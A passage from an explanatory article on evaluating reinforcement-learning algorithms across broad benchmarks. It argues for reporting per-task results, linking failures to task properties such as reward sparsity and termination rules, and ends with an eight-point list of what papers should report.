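The problems with averages do not justify going back to small benchmarks, because broad benchmarks revealed weaknesses in MBPO and CrossQ that did not show up on Gym. Nauman and colleagues first reported that CrossQ's performance did not transfer to their 40 tasks, and the follow-up study then investigated the cause.

A broad benchmark exposes failures only if readers can see the results for each task. An algorithm that scores 0.90 on eight tasks and 0 on seven has the same mean as one that scores 0.48 on all 15. The first could be excellent for an engineer whose robot has to do something similar to one of the eight successful tasks, and useless for someone else. Jordan and colleagues prefer the mean to the IQM when reliability on every task matters, because the mean includes the worst runs. But the mean still does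 not show which tasks those runs came from.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil want researchers to connect failures with measurable properties of tasks, such as the scale of the rewards and how smoothly the observations change. Researchers have already done this for sparse rewards. The off-policy algorithm TD3 works well when rewards are frequent and fails when they are sparse, but it can succeed if it also uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at the goal it happened to reach. A user who knows this can choose a method before running a benchmark.

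Evers and colleagues found another possible connection in EfficientTDMPC, which can penalize plans with uncertain predicted returns when it revisits old states to improve its policy. In tests on eight tasks with eight seeds each, the penalty helped only on the tasks that can end early. It did not help on HumanoidBench's crawling task, which does not end early, and this suggests that the termination rule matters more than the suite. Evers and colleagues have not tested whether this pattern holds on other benchmarks, and Zhao and colleagues note that the field still has no systematic account of which techniques suit which tasks.

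Such a map is useful only if it predicts results on new tasks. For example, if large differences between state and reward scales cause MBPO's reward predictions to collapse, researchers should be able to measure those scales on an unfamiliar suite and predict where MBPO will fail. They could then rescale the targets on those tasks and check whether the reward predictions recover. Without such tests, researchers relying on a list of past failures could easily mistake a coincidence for a cause.

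### What a paper should report

For a claim of progress to be useful outside the tasks tested, readers need enough information to recalculate the ranking for their own purposes and see where it might fail. A paper should therefore report:

1. **The exact tasks.** Researchers should give the suite version, the robot's body, the termination rule and the action repeat. "HumanoidBench" alone does not tell readers whether the robot has hands.
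2. **How they chose the tasks.** They should say whether they picked the tasks before seeing any results, list the tasks they used to design and tune the algorithm, and report scores on the remaining tasks separately.
3. **Every task's results at several budgets.** Learning curves and tables at 100,000, 200,000, 500,000 and a million steps let readers see when a lead appears or disappears. Researchers should also say whether each score is a final value, an average or a maximum.
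4. **Raw scores and the formula for normalizing them.** This includes random scores, targets and baseline returns, so that others can check whether a different scale changes the order.
5. **More than one average.** A mean alongside the IQM helps to reveal failed runs. Researchers should state the weight of each suite and show whether reasonable changes in the weights produce a different winner.
6. **The source of every baseline.** For each competitor, they should say who ran it, with which code, settings and number of seeds. If they copy scores, they should rerun the baseline on at least a few tasks to check that the scores still hold.
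7. **The full cost.** This means the environment steps and computing used for tuning as well as for the final runs, with measured times on named hardware.
8. **The failures and a test of their cause.** Researchers should name the tasks on which the algorithm did worse than a simple baseline. If they think they know why, they should change that one factor and rerun the comparison.

Even complete reporting cannot show that an algorithm will work on a suite it has not been tested on. Researchers who claim that it will should state in advance which new tasks they expect it to learn and which they expect it to fail, then run it on those tasks without changing its settings.
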